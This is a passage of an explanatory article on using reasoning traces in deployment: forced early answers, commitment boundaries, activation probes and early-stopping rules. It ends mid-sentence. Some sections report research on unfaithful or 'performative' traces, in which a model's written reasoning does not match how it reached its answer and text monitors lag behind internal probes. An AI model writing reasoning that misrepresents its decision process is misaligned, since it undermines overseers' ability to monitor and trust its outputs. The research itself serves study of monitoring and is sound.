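# Using Reasoning Traces in Deployment: Early Answers, Shortened Reasoning and Flags for Unreliable Outputs

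## What a reasoning trace is and what a deployer can do with it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. For a mathematics problem, the trace may contain a first attempt, a check, a second method and a correction, while the answer is a single number. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach widely visible. Both models combined long traces with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes.

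The deployer, meaning whoever puts such a model to use, pays for the trace and waits for it. The deployer also has to decide what to do with the trace, and the options depend on how the model produces it and who can access it.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. This process is the same when a model reasons. The trace and the answer form one continuous string, divided by special tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a format with an opening marker, the trace, an end-of-thinking marker and the answer, in that order. The model ends its own trace by producing the end-of-thinking marker, but anyone who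 controls the string can insert the marker sooner because it is a token like any other.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the intermediate text helps. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out a computation whose number of steps grows with the problem. A model that writes down partial results can build on them in later passes. In an idealized analysis that the paper cites, a transformer (the standard architecture) that may write *t*(*n*) tokens on an input of length *n* can simulate any *t*(*n*)-step computation of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer. This result shows what written steps make possible, but it does not guarantee that a particular sentence in a real trace contributed to the answer.

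Traces grow long because models try alternative solutions, reconsider intermediate conclusions and repeat checks. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model sometimes keeps writing after it has everything it needs for a correct answer. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens (86 percent) are reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both bill reasoning tokens as output. According to Anthropic's guide, *Thinking*, leaving the trace's text out of the response shortens the wait for the first visible words, but customers still pay for the full trace.

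### Forcing an answer early

To find out what a model would answer if its trace ended now, one can end it and look. The result is a forced answer, and it takes four steps:

1. Cut the trace at some point, usually at the end of a sentence.
2. Insert the end-of-thinking marker, as if the model had finished.
3. Add an answer prefix, meaning the opening characters of an answer in the required format. For multiple-choice questions Datta and colleagues used `{"answer": "`, after which the natural next token is a letter from A to D.
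4. Decode, that is, let the model continue from there, and read off the answer or the probabilities of all the candidate answers.

In symbols, with *x* for the question, *R*₁ … *R*ᵢ for the first *i* sentences of the trace, τ for the marker, *P* for the prefix and *M* for the model, the forced answer is

*A*ᵢ ~ *M*( · | *x*, *R*₁ … *R*ᵢ, τ, *P* ).

Doing this after every sentence gives the answer trajectory (*A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ), where *A*₀ is the answer with no reasoning. The forced answers branch off the original trace and are never added to it, so they don't affect the reasoning that follows.

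Suppose a user asks a model what an 80-euro ticket costs after its price rises by 25 percent and then falls by 25 percent. An invented trace of seven sentences might give the following trajectory.

| Step | Sentence in the trace | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 80 |
| 1 | The price goes up by 25 percent and then down by 25 percent. | 80 |
| 2 | A quarter of 80 is 20, so it goes up to 100. | 100 |
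| 3 | Then it falls by the same percentage, so maybe the two cancel. | 80 |
| 4 | But the fall applies to 100, and a quarter of 100 is 25. | 75 |
| 5 | 100 minus 25 is 75. | 75 |
| 6 | Check: 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 75. | 75 |
| 7 | So the ticket costs 75 euros. | 75 |

The 100 at step 2 is a brief flip. The forced answer changes to the number that the trace has just produced, then changes again one sentence later. The change from 80 to 75 at step 4 is a lasting switch. Step 4 is therefore the commitment boundary, the step after which the forced answer stays the same as the final one. Steps 5 to 7 use tokens without changing the answer, although step 6 is a real check that would have mattered if step 4 had been wrong.

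The boundary is clear only in hindsight, because at step 2 nobody can tell whether 100 will last. Datta and colleagues therefore accept a new answer only once it has held for *k* steps in a row. With *k* = 2, this filter never accepts the 100 and accepts the 75 at step 5, one sentence late. On numeric problems, the forced answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched an average of 7.15 times per trace before filtering and 1.64 times after. Random sampling does not explain the extra switches, because Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable token at each step. They attribute the switches to sensitivity to the nearby text.

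The method works best where answers are short and easy to compare. For numeric problems, the researchers kept only questions whose correct answer is a single token. For search queries, they had to count two queries as the same when their similarity score passed 0.9. Program code is harder still. Nguyen and colleagues found that code answers averaged about 600 tokens and that their openings were mostly boilerplate, so each forced answer takes a lot of compute and its first tokens reveal little.

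Forcing an answer is also an intervention. The marker appears where the model would not have put it, and the model may continue its derivation in the answer itself. The trajectory therefore records how the model behaves when interrupted, which is good evidence of when the answer settled but not a direct measurement of the model's internal opinion.

### Where the technique came from

The forced answer began as a test of whether written reasoning affected a model's answer at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) called it early answering ("chain of thought" is the older name for step-by-step reasoning in text). The main model was an ordinary chat assistant with 175 billion parameters that reasoned because the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. On eight multiple-choice test sets, the researchers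 collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, cut each sample after every sentence, asked for an answer at each cut, and counted how often it matched the answer after the complete text.

The area over the curve summarizes how much cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. It is near zero when the truncated reasoning almost always leads to the same answer as the full reasoning. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, which consists of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on the easier half of ARC, which consists of grade-school science questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets. In a related test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not help that model.

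A low score on this measure may reflect an easy question more than a trace the model didn't use. Without any reasoning, the model already scored 96 percent on the easy science questions, compared with 28 percent on AQuA, and a model that can answer without reasoning has little reason to change its answer. Similarly, on seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning less often than a 13-billion-parameter one. The suspicion that low scores reflect easy questions seems to be behind *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later replication that tested whether the size result holds beyond one company's models.

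Work on early stopping took over the measurement and changed the question. If the last sentences do not move the answer, a deployer may not want to pay for them. Researchers also made the test finer by looking at probabilities, since an answer can stay the same while the model's hold on it grows. *LIFT* (2025) scores step *i* of a trace **r** as

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *q*, **r**) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁),

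the drop in the log-probability of answer *a* to question *q* when step *i* and everything after it disappear. If the full trace gives the answer a probability of 0.95 and the shortened one gives 0.90, the drop is 0.05. If the shortened one gives 0.05, it is 2.9. Probabilities and trajectories together also help to pick out low-commitment outputs, a working name for answers on which the model had not firmly settled, because the forced-answer probability was low or the switches came late or repeatedly.

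### Probes, monitors, faithfulness and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes to produce each token. The probe of Datta and colleagues takes the vector *h*ᵢ of activations at the end of sentence *i*, in one layer, and computes *m*ᵢ = σ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*), where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training labels come from answer trajectories. In the ticket example, steps 4 to 7 would count as safe to stop and steps 0 to 3 as too early. Once trained, the probe needs no forced answers, so it takes little compute to run. It learns whether the current answer will match the final one, but the labels contain no information about whether the final answer is correct.

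A monitor is a person or a second model that reads traces to find errors or misconduct. It can only catch what the trace contains.

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes the information and steps that produced the answer. Anthropic, in a post on whether reasoning models say what they think, points out that there is no specific reason why a written trace must match the process behind it. Faithfulness differs from validity, which is whether the steps are sound, and Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to measure both. A trace can contain a valid proof that played no part in the answer, and a faithful trace can include a mistake that led to the answer. If a model settles on its answer early, that doesn't prove its trace is unfaithful, because, as Lanham and colleagues note about their own test, reasoning that comes after the conclusion may still be an accurate account of it.

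AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The score orders five of the six wrong–right pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a deployer still has to choose a threshold, and the number of errors that threshold misses also depends on how often the model is wrong.

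### Who can reach what

Much of this is unavailable to a company that rents a model through a closed API, the interface its software uses to send requests to the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic return at most a summary of the trace. Forced answers are unavailable too. Anthropic rejects requests that write the beginning of the model's reply on Claude 4.6 and later models. A hard token limit is a poor substitute because, with OpenAI, a request that hits the limit during the reasoning can return no visible answer, and the customer still pays. The remaining control is an effort setting, which makes the model reason more or less overall.

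Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can give deployers the full trace. OpenAI's hosted models do not, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts of its open-weight model can pass the full trace on.

| | User of a closed API | Host of an open-weight model | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
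| Text of the trace | A summary or nothing | In full | In full |
| Length of the trace | Token count or bill | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities inside the trace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activations, hence probes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forced answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control over length | Effort setting, token limit | Any stopping rule | Any stopping rule, and training |
| Control over who reads the trace | Only over what the provider returns | For its own service | For all customers of its API |

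Some deployers don't fit neatly into one column. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, reports in *Reasoning Tokens* that most models and providers make the reasoning text available. A customer using one of these can read and store traces without access to the model's activations.

### Three decisions and four policies

A deployer has to decide when to stop the trace, whether to release the answer that follows, and what part of the trace to show and to keep. Four policies give different answers:

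- Stop once the answer has settled: a rule ends the trace at the point where more text is unlikely to change the answer, and the deployer saves the remaining tokens (early stopping).
- Use the trace to flag doubtful answers: the deployer computes a score from the trace, releases the answers that pass a threshold, and sends the others to review, retry or refusal (selective answering).
- Judge the answer without the trace: reviewers check the answer on its own merits, so that persuasive reasoning cannot lead them to accept a wrong one (over-trust).
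- Keep the whole trace and limit who sees it: the deployer stores the full text for monitors and later investigation, and users get the answer with little or none of the reasoning.

Some of these policies combine easily. A hospital could use a score from the trace to flag doubtful answers and still have its doctors review them without seeing the reasoning. Other policies conflict, since a trace that stops early leaves a monitor less to read. Customers of a closed API can fully adopt only the third policy. For the first they have only the effort setting, and for the second and fourth they have only whatever summary the provider returns.

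## The case for stopping once the answer has settled

If a model halfway through its trace would already give its final answer, generating the second half costs money and keeps the user waiting without changing the answer. This is true even if the answer is wrong, because the rest of the trace would not have corrected it. The case for stopping early therefore depends on evidence that a large part of an ordinary trace comes after the answer has settled. Four studies from 2026 provide most of that evidence, and they agree on this main point but disagree about when it holds.

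### How much text follows the last change of answer

The most direct way to measure the surplus is to find the last change in the answer trajectory and count the tokens after it. Datta and colleagues define the final-switch index as the last step whose forced answer differs from the next one:

*f* = max { *i* : *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁ },

with *f* = −1 if the answer never changes. In the ticket example *f* is 3, the step before the lasting switch to 75. Everything after step *f* + 1 is text that follows the last switch.

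One brief flip near the end can distort this index badly. Suppose the forced answer settles at sentence 10 of 100, changes at sentence 90 and changes back at sentence 91. Only the last nine sentences then count as surplus. Hold-for-*k* smoothing, the filter that accepts a new answer only after *k* steps in a row, deals with this by replacing each forced answer *A*ᵢ with

*B*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ if *A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ = … = *A*ᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

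With *k* = 2, the smoothed answer in this example changes for the last time at sentence 11, and the surplus grows from 9 sentences to 89. The filter uses only earlier steps, so it can run while the model is still writing.

On Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and that an average of 760 tokens followed the last switch. For a service that writes 50 tokens a second, that would be about 15 seconds of waiting per query. The averages cover four quite different tasks:

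| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Traces in which the smoothed answer changed | Tokens after the last switch, unsmoothed | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 647 | 856 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 148 | 107 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 555 | 867 |
| Numeric problems | 77% | 847 | 1,193 |

The 760 figure matches the mean of the smoothed column. The unsmoothed mean is about 550, so more than a quarter of the headline figure depends on treating brief changes of answer as noise. The token counts also seem to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. In tool selection, the answer never changed in nearly every trace, which makes all the tokens in those traces surplus by definition, yet the reported surplus before smoothing is 41 percent. If the counts do leave out these traces, the average understates what a perfect stopping rule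 could save, but the tool-selection entries rest on a few dozen traces at most.

Early stopping looks best for tool selection, which software agents do repeatedly. In 98 percent of the tool-selection traces, Qwen3-4B would have named the same tool at every step, including before it had written any reasoning. On numeric problems, by contrast, reasoning changed the answer about three quarters of the time, so a deployer who skipped the trace altogether would lose a lot. Even there, 43 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer, or 52 percent with smoothing.

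The surplus persists on harder questions. Before smoothing, half of the tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, came after the last switch. The share was 46 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 16 percent on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was only 5 percent, so nearly all the answers that settled were wrong. These results support stopping early to save tokens, but they give no reason to trust an answer because it has settled.

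Another comparison in the same data may be more useful to customers of closed APIs, who have only an effort setting. When the researchers raised the effort of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, from medium to high, the text after the last switch in its answer on numeric problems grew from 307 to 824 tokens. Some of the text that a higher setting adds therefore comes after the answer has stopped changing.

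The same redundancy appears when no answers are forced. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted answer proposals, the sentences in which a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They sampled about 9,400 traces from three open models with 32 billion parameters, on three mathematics sets and two multiple-choice sets, and used a second language model to find the proposals. Between 84 and 89 percent of the traces, depending on the model, contained only one distinct answer, but the average trace contained about eight proposals. Traces with a single distinct answer repeated it somewhat less, between 4.7 and 8.6 times on average.

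This count is a useful check on the forced-answer results because nothing interrupts the model. It misses answers that the model was leaning towards but never wrote down, so a model that proposed only one answer may still have switched from another earlier. The count does show that once a model has written an answer, it usually comes back to the same one.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how firmly a model holds its answer at each point in the trace. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability of its most likely first token. If *X*ᵢ is the text that forces the answer after sentence *i*, the step confidence is

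*p*ᵢ = maxₐ *P*(*a* | *X*ᵢ),

where *a* ranges over the possible next tokens. The gain from sentence *i* is Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain.

Suppose the step confidence in the ticket example ran 0.40, 0.42, 0.55, 0.45, 0.93, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 from step 0 to step 7. The largest gain, 0.48, is at step 4, where the answer also changes for the last time. The two definitions need not agree, because step confidence measures how strongly the model favours whichever answer is ahead. The largest jump could in principle occur when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer that it later drops.

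The jump in confidence tends to be abrupt and lasting. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest gain in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. At most steps, confidence was close to either its level with no reasoning or its level at the end. Across the three models and four test sets, confidence after the boundary always stayed above the midpoint between those two levels.

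The position of the boundary varied widely by model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. When the boundary was at 13 percent, the remaining 87 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the model had committed to an answer.

A stopping rule has to preserve the text before the boundary. There, many traces of gpt-oss-20b passed through one or more intermediate guesses, to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.69 before it dropped them. On MATH-500, these traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went directly to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Separate traces of the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong guesses, which suggests that the guesses were not random.

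These figures all come from a filtered sample. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one, because a high probability for "4" could point to either 49 or 420. This last filter removed about 9 percent of traces overall but 51 of gemma's 90 on AIME 2025, so the model's early boundary on that set is based on 39 traces.

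Leaving out the easy questions probably makes the case for early stopping look weaker than it is, because the whole trace may be surplus on those questions. Requiring a large gain in the correct answer has the opposite effect, because it favours traces with a clear rise and a right answer at the end, and removes those in which the model hovered between answers, ended up wrong or reasoned its way out of a correct first guess. The boundary positions therefore describe traces in which reasoning clearly helped. They do not estimate the share of tokens that a service could save across its traffic, which will include all of these kinds of trace.

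### Whether the later text does any work

If cutting the trace at the boundary gives the same answer, the rest was unnecessary on that occasion, but it may still influence the answer when it is present. Scalena and colleagues tested for such influence by corrupting numbers in traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for AIME 2025 problems. They randomly selected a fixed percentage of the numbers, shifted each by between one and five, and forced a new answer.

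| Numbers corrupted | Answer kept when the corruption is before the boundary | Answer kept when the corruption is after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, and it fits the view that the answer depends on the text before the boundary. But the two columns aren't directly comparable. For the first, the researchers corrupted the text up to the boundary and deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text where it might have caught the damage. For the second, they kept the full trace, so the model could still read a clean derivation in the earlier part. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model's later checks would repair an error made before the boundary.

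In the bottom right cell, where half of the numbers after the boundary were wrong, 28 percent of the answers changed. The model evidently still uses this text, and errors in it can change the answer. Scalena and colleagues call post-boundary reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That fairly describes the usual case, in which the later text agrees with the earlier text, but these results don't support a broader claim. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later text may help with follow-up questions or with the model's confidence, which forced answers do not measure.

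Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence explains why it keeps checking an answer that isn't going to change. After each proposed answer, they appended a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then compared the rating with whether the model stopped there. The rank correlation was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a single trace. The highest possible correlation was just under 0.6 rather than 1, because most proposals are not the last in their trace. The relationship is still weak, so a deployer could not find the final proposal by asking the model how sure it is.

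The activations behind those ratings were more informative. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average activations at low-confidence proposals from those at high-confidence proposals to get a direction they could add to the model's activations while it wrote. Adding it after a mid-trace proposal shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens, while subtracting it lengthened the text by 2,511. Accuracy barely changed in either case. The result suggests that some internal state related to confidence affects how long a model keeps checking, and that this state can lag well behind the point where the answer settles. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove models normally use this direction to decide when to stop. In one of the three models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's outputs), the direction's strength without intervention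 did not correlate with stopping.

### Answers that appear in the activations before the text

If a reader could see from the text that a model had settled, stopping would be easy. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how far the text lags behind. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, and tried to predict the model's final choice from successive portions of each trace in three ways:

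- An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the activations at each token so far, predicted the answer from the model's internals.
- A forced answer came from the model itself.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer that the model was leaning towards, or returned "N/A" if the text gave no clear indication.

Pooling was essential to the probe. On DeepSeek-R1, the pooled probe predicted the final choice with 88 percent accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace, whereas a probe given only one token's activations reached 32 percent, barely above chance.

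On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were already highly accurate when the trace began. The monitor was much less accurate at first but caught up as the trace went on. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, so accuracy from the text and from the internal signals rose roughly together. Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast by comparing the slopes of the accuracy curves. A value near zero means the probe and the monitor gain accuracy at the same rate, and a high value means the monitor gains faster as the text reveals an answer that was already detectable with the probe.

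| Gap in slope, probe against monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90 percent probability to one option from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

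Part of the monitor's lag comes from its instructions, which were not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor that guessed sooner would have scored higher near the start. But the instructions were the same for both test sets, so they can't explain the difference between the two sets.

The MMLU result is the most favourable evidence in this group for a deployer. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's trace as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident, and took the probe's choice as the answer, they saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. Someone who reads only the text can't benefit as much, because they will notice late that the answer has settled.

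### Whether "wait" marks real doubt

Reasoning traces contain many sentences that begin with "wait", "but" or "hmm". If these mark points where the answer could still change, a stopping rule should treat them as a reason to continue. Boppana and colleagues conclude that they mostly reflect real uncertainty, but Scalena and colleagues found them just as often after the answer had stopped changing as before.

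Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout with its other MMLU traces. They had a language model label each step that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. These made up 2.0 percent of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5 percent in the others. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS 120B. They write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, which overstates a difference of about two to one.

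Within each trace, Scalena and colleagues counted the sentences on each side of the boundary that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. They found no such word that was consistently more common on one side across the three models.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Traces on questions that are hard for the model can contain more turns throughout, including after the answer has settled. The samples also barely overlap, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, and most of the consistently confident traces would come from those questions. Boppana and colleagues found mixed results when they tested whether turns within a trace cluster around shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond it did not,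 and GPT-OSS 120B reconsidered less often after a shift on that set.

Cheng and colleagues found that a backtracking word directly followed between 52 and 62 percent of mid-trace proposals, but fewer than 2 percent of final ones. A word like "wait" is therefore a good sign that the model will continue, but a poor sign that the answer will change, since more than four fifths of the traces never propose a second answer. A deployer might reasonably count such words as a rough indication that a question is hard for the model. But using an individual "wait" to decide whether to stop would spend compute on many checks that leave the answer unchanged.

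Some of the turns matter, however. One MMLU question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding option rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model corrected the version and changed its answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90 percent confidence would have returned the Python 2 answer.

### Task difficulty or model family

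The other disagreement matters more for predicting the savings. Boppana and colleagues attribute the amount of surplus reasoning mainly to task difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family has a stronger effect.

Each group's study design somewhat favours its own conclusion. Boppana and colleagues used only two large models but compared tests of very different difficulty, one of recall and one of graduate-level science. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer immediately, which also removed much of the variation in difficulty. The gap between model families remained across all the test sets, since gemma's latest boundary position, 23 percent, is well before gpt-oss-20b's earliest, 43 percent.

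Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the same MMLU questions through distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the start. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The same questions were harder for the smallest model, so differences between models partly reflect differences in difficulty.

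Results from Datta and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Whether the answer changed during reasoning depended mostly on the task. Across six combinations of model and effort setting, the unsmoothed answer never changed in 8 to 31 percent of numeric traces, 50 to 68 percent of multiple-choice traces and 87 to 99 percent of tool selections. How long a model kept reasoning after its last change of answer depended more on the model and its settings. On numeric problems, the share of tokens after that change ranged from 25 percent for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort to 51 percent for two of the larger Qwen3 models. The slope comparison above shows the same pattern, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B almost identical on MMLU and far apart on GPQA-Diamond.

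Deployers can probably guess from the task whether stopping early would save much. To find out how much, they need to force early answers on a sample of their own service's traces, and they should measure again if the model or effort setting changes.

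## How stopping rules decide when to stop

Since the point where an answer settles is clear only in hindsight, a deployer who wants to save tokens has to guess it while the model is still writing. Nguyen and colleagues list more than a dozen published rules for making this guess and describe them as versions of one general procedure.

### The general algorithm

The procedure has four parts:

- A checkpoint function picks the places where the software considers stopping, such as the end of every sentence or every "wait".
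- A check computes a score for whether the text so far is enough to answer from.
- A threshold turns the score into a decision.
- An intervention ends the trace, usually by adding the end-of-thinking marker.

```
trace = empty
while the model has not ended the trace and length(trace) < maximum:
    trace = trace + next token
    if checkpoint(question, trace):
        score = check(question, trace)
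        if score >= threshold:
            trace = trace + end-of-thinking marker
            break
answer = model(question, trace)
```

Many checks need extra text, such as a forced answer. This text never enters the trace, but it still uses tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues count it along with the trace and the final answer. Suppose a rule cuts a trace from 3,000 tokens to 2,000 but runs 40 checks of 30 tokens each. The checks use 1,200 tokens, which is 200 more than the rule saves by shortening the trace.

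All stopping rules of this kind require the deployer to control the model's reasoning text, so customers of closed APIs can't use them. The rules differ mainly in how they check whether to stop, which also determines what else the deployer needs access to.

### Fixed token limits

The simplest rule stops the reasoning at a set number of tokens, without any check. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced. When the trace reaches the limit, the software adds the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:". The same technique can lengthen a trace. If the model tries to finish before a minimum length, the software blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait", which prompts the model to check its answer or try another approach.

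A fixed limit uses no extra tokens, and the deployer knows the maximum bill in advance. However, the limit is the same for easy and hard questions. When Yang and colleagues ended traces after 20 percent of the reasoning steps, 60.8 percent of the originally correct answers were still correct on MATH-500, compared with 35.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond. A limit that saves many tokens on easy questions will therefore end the reasoning too early on many hard ones.

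Customers of a closed API can at least write a limit into the prompt, although the model may exceed it. In the same paper, a stated limit shortened the output of Qwen3-14B by 39 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the much harder AIME 2024, the output grew from 10,859 tokens to 11,573.

### Agreement between successive forced answers

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) forces an answer after each sentence and ends the trace at the first step where the last *k* answers agree, the same condition as in hold-for-*k* smoothing. In the ticket example, with *k* = 2 and counting from the first sentence, the rule stops at step 5 with the right answer of 75. It doesn't stop sooner only because the forced answer happened to change at every earlier sentence. If the model had spent two sentences restating the question, the rule would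 have stopped with the wrong answer of 80.

Liu and Wang's results show how serious this weakness is. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the rule cut the tokens generated by a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 37 percent, and accuracy rose from 35.0 to 38.4 percent. On MATH-500 it cut tokens by 75 percent, but accuracy fell from 91 to 55 percent. They write in the abstract that their methods cause "little or no accuracy drop", which is true of this rule on the factual questions but not on harder mathematics.

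An early forced answer depends heavily on how the software asks for it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports that two differently worded prompts produced different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of a trace. Agreement between early answers is therefore better used as a precondition for stopping than as proof that the reasoning is finished.

DynaSor, a method by Fu and colleagues, spaces its checks further apart. It forces an answer at regular intervals, such as every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, as Tan, He and colleagues explain in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025). It prompts for the answer with a sentence in which the model appears to announce that it has suddenly found it. Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested a version that ends the trace after three matching answers in a row. With an interval of 64 tokens, the first and third answers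 are 128 tokens apart, so the model always reasons somewhat past the point where its answer settled. In their tests, DynaSor shortened outputs by only 7 to 16 percent on average, but average accuracy never fell by more than half a point.

Liu and Wang also tried making the end-of-thinking marker more likely, which requires no forced answers. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. Their method raises the marker's logit *y*_τ at each step:

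*y*_τ ← *y*_τ + α · (max *y* − mean *y*).

If the marker's logit is average, the boost closes a fraction α of the gap between it and the top token's logit. Liu and Wang argue that the boost encourages stopping only when the model is confident, because the gap is largest when one token stands out. But that token may well be "wait", which continues the reasoning. On MATH-500, the boost lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91 to 68 percent, while another model of the same size, QwQ-32B, wrote 2 percent more tokens than without it.

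### Confidence in a trial answer

Two forced answers can agree even though the model holds both of them weakly. DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, measures how strongly the model favours a single trial answer:

1. Wait until the model writes "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought.
2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
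3. Compute the confidence *C* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*), where *p*ⱼ is the probability of the most likely token at position *j* of the trial answer.
4. If *C* exceeds 0.95, end the trace. Otherwise discard the trial answer, restore the "Wait" and continue.

For a trial answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, *C* is 0.944, and the model continues reasoning.

The choice of trigger word affects how often the rule can be applied. In MATH-500 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, "Wait" divided the text into about 15 pieces of 260 tokens each, and DEER ended 88 percent of the traces early. "Alternatively" divided the text into only about five pieces, and DEER ended 55 percent early. The rarer trigger saved fewer tokens (27 percent rather than 33), but accuracy was about one point higher.

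Yang and colleagues report that DEER saves tokens and raises average accuracy, with larger gains when they capped the total length more tightly. In one of their examples, the unmodified model got different answers from two methods and kept checking until it reached the length limit, without giving a final answer. Part of the accuracy gain therefore probably comes from getting answers out of traces that would otherwise be cut off. A deployer with a generous length limit can expect less of this benefit.

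Some models are also too confident for this check. For the Qwen3 family, DEER has a second condition: the model must produce the end-of-thinking marker by itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that confidence alone gave lower accuracy than the marker alone.

EntroCut replaces confidence with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. At a word such as "Wait", Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EntroCut*, add the end-of-thinking marker and the words "So the final answer is". They then average the entropy of the next *m* tokens:

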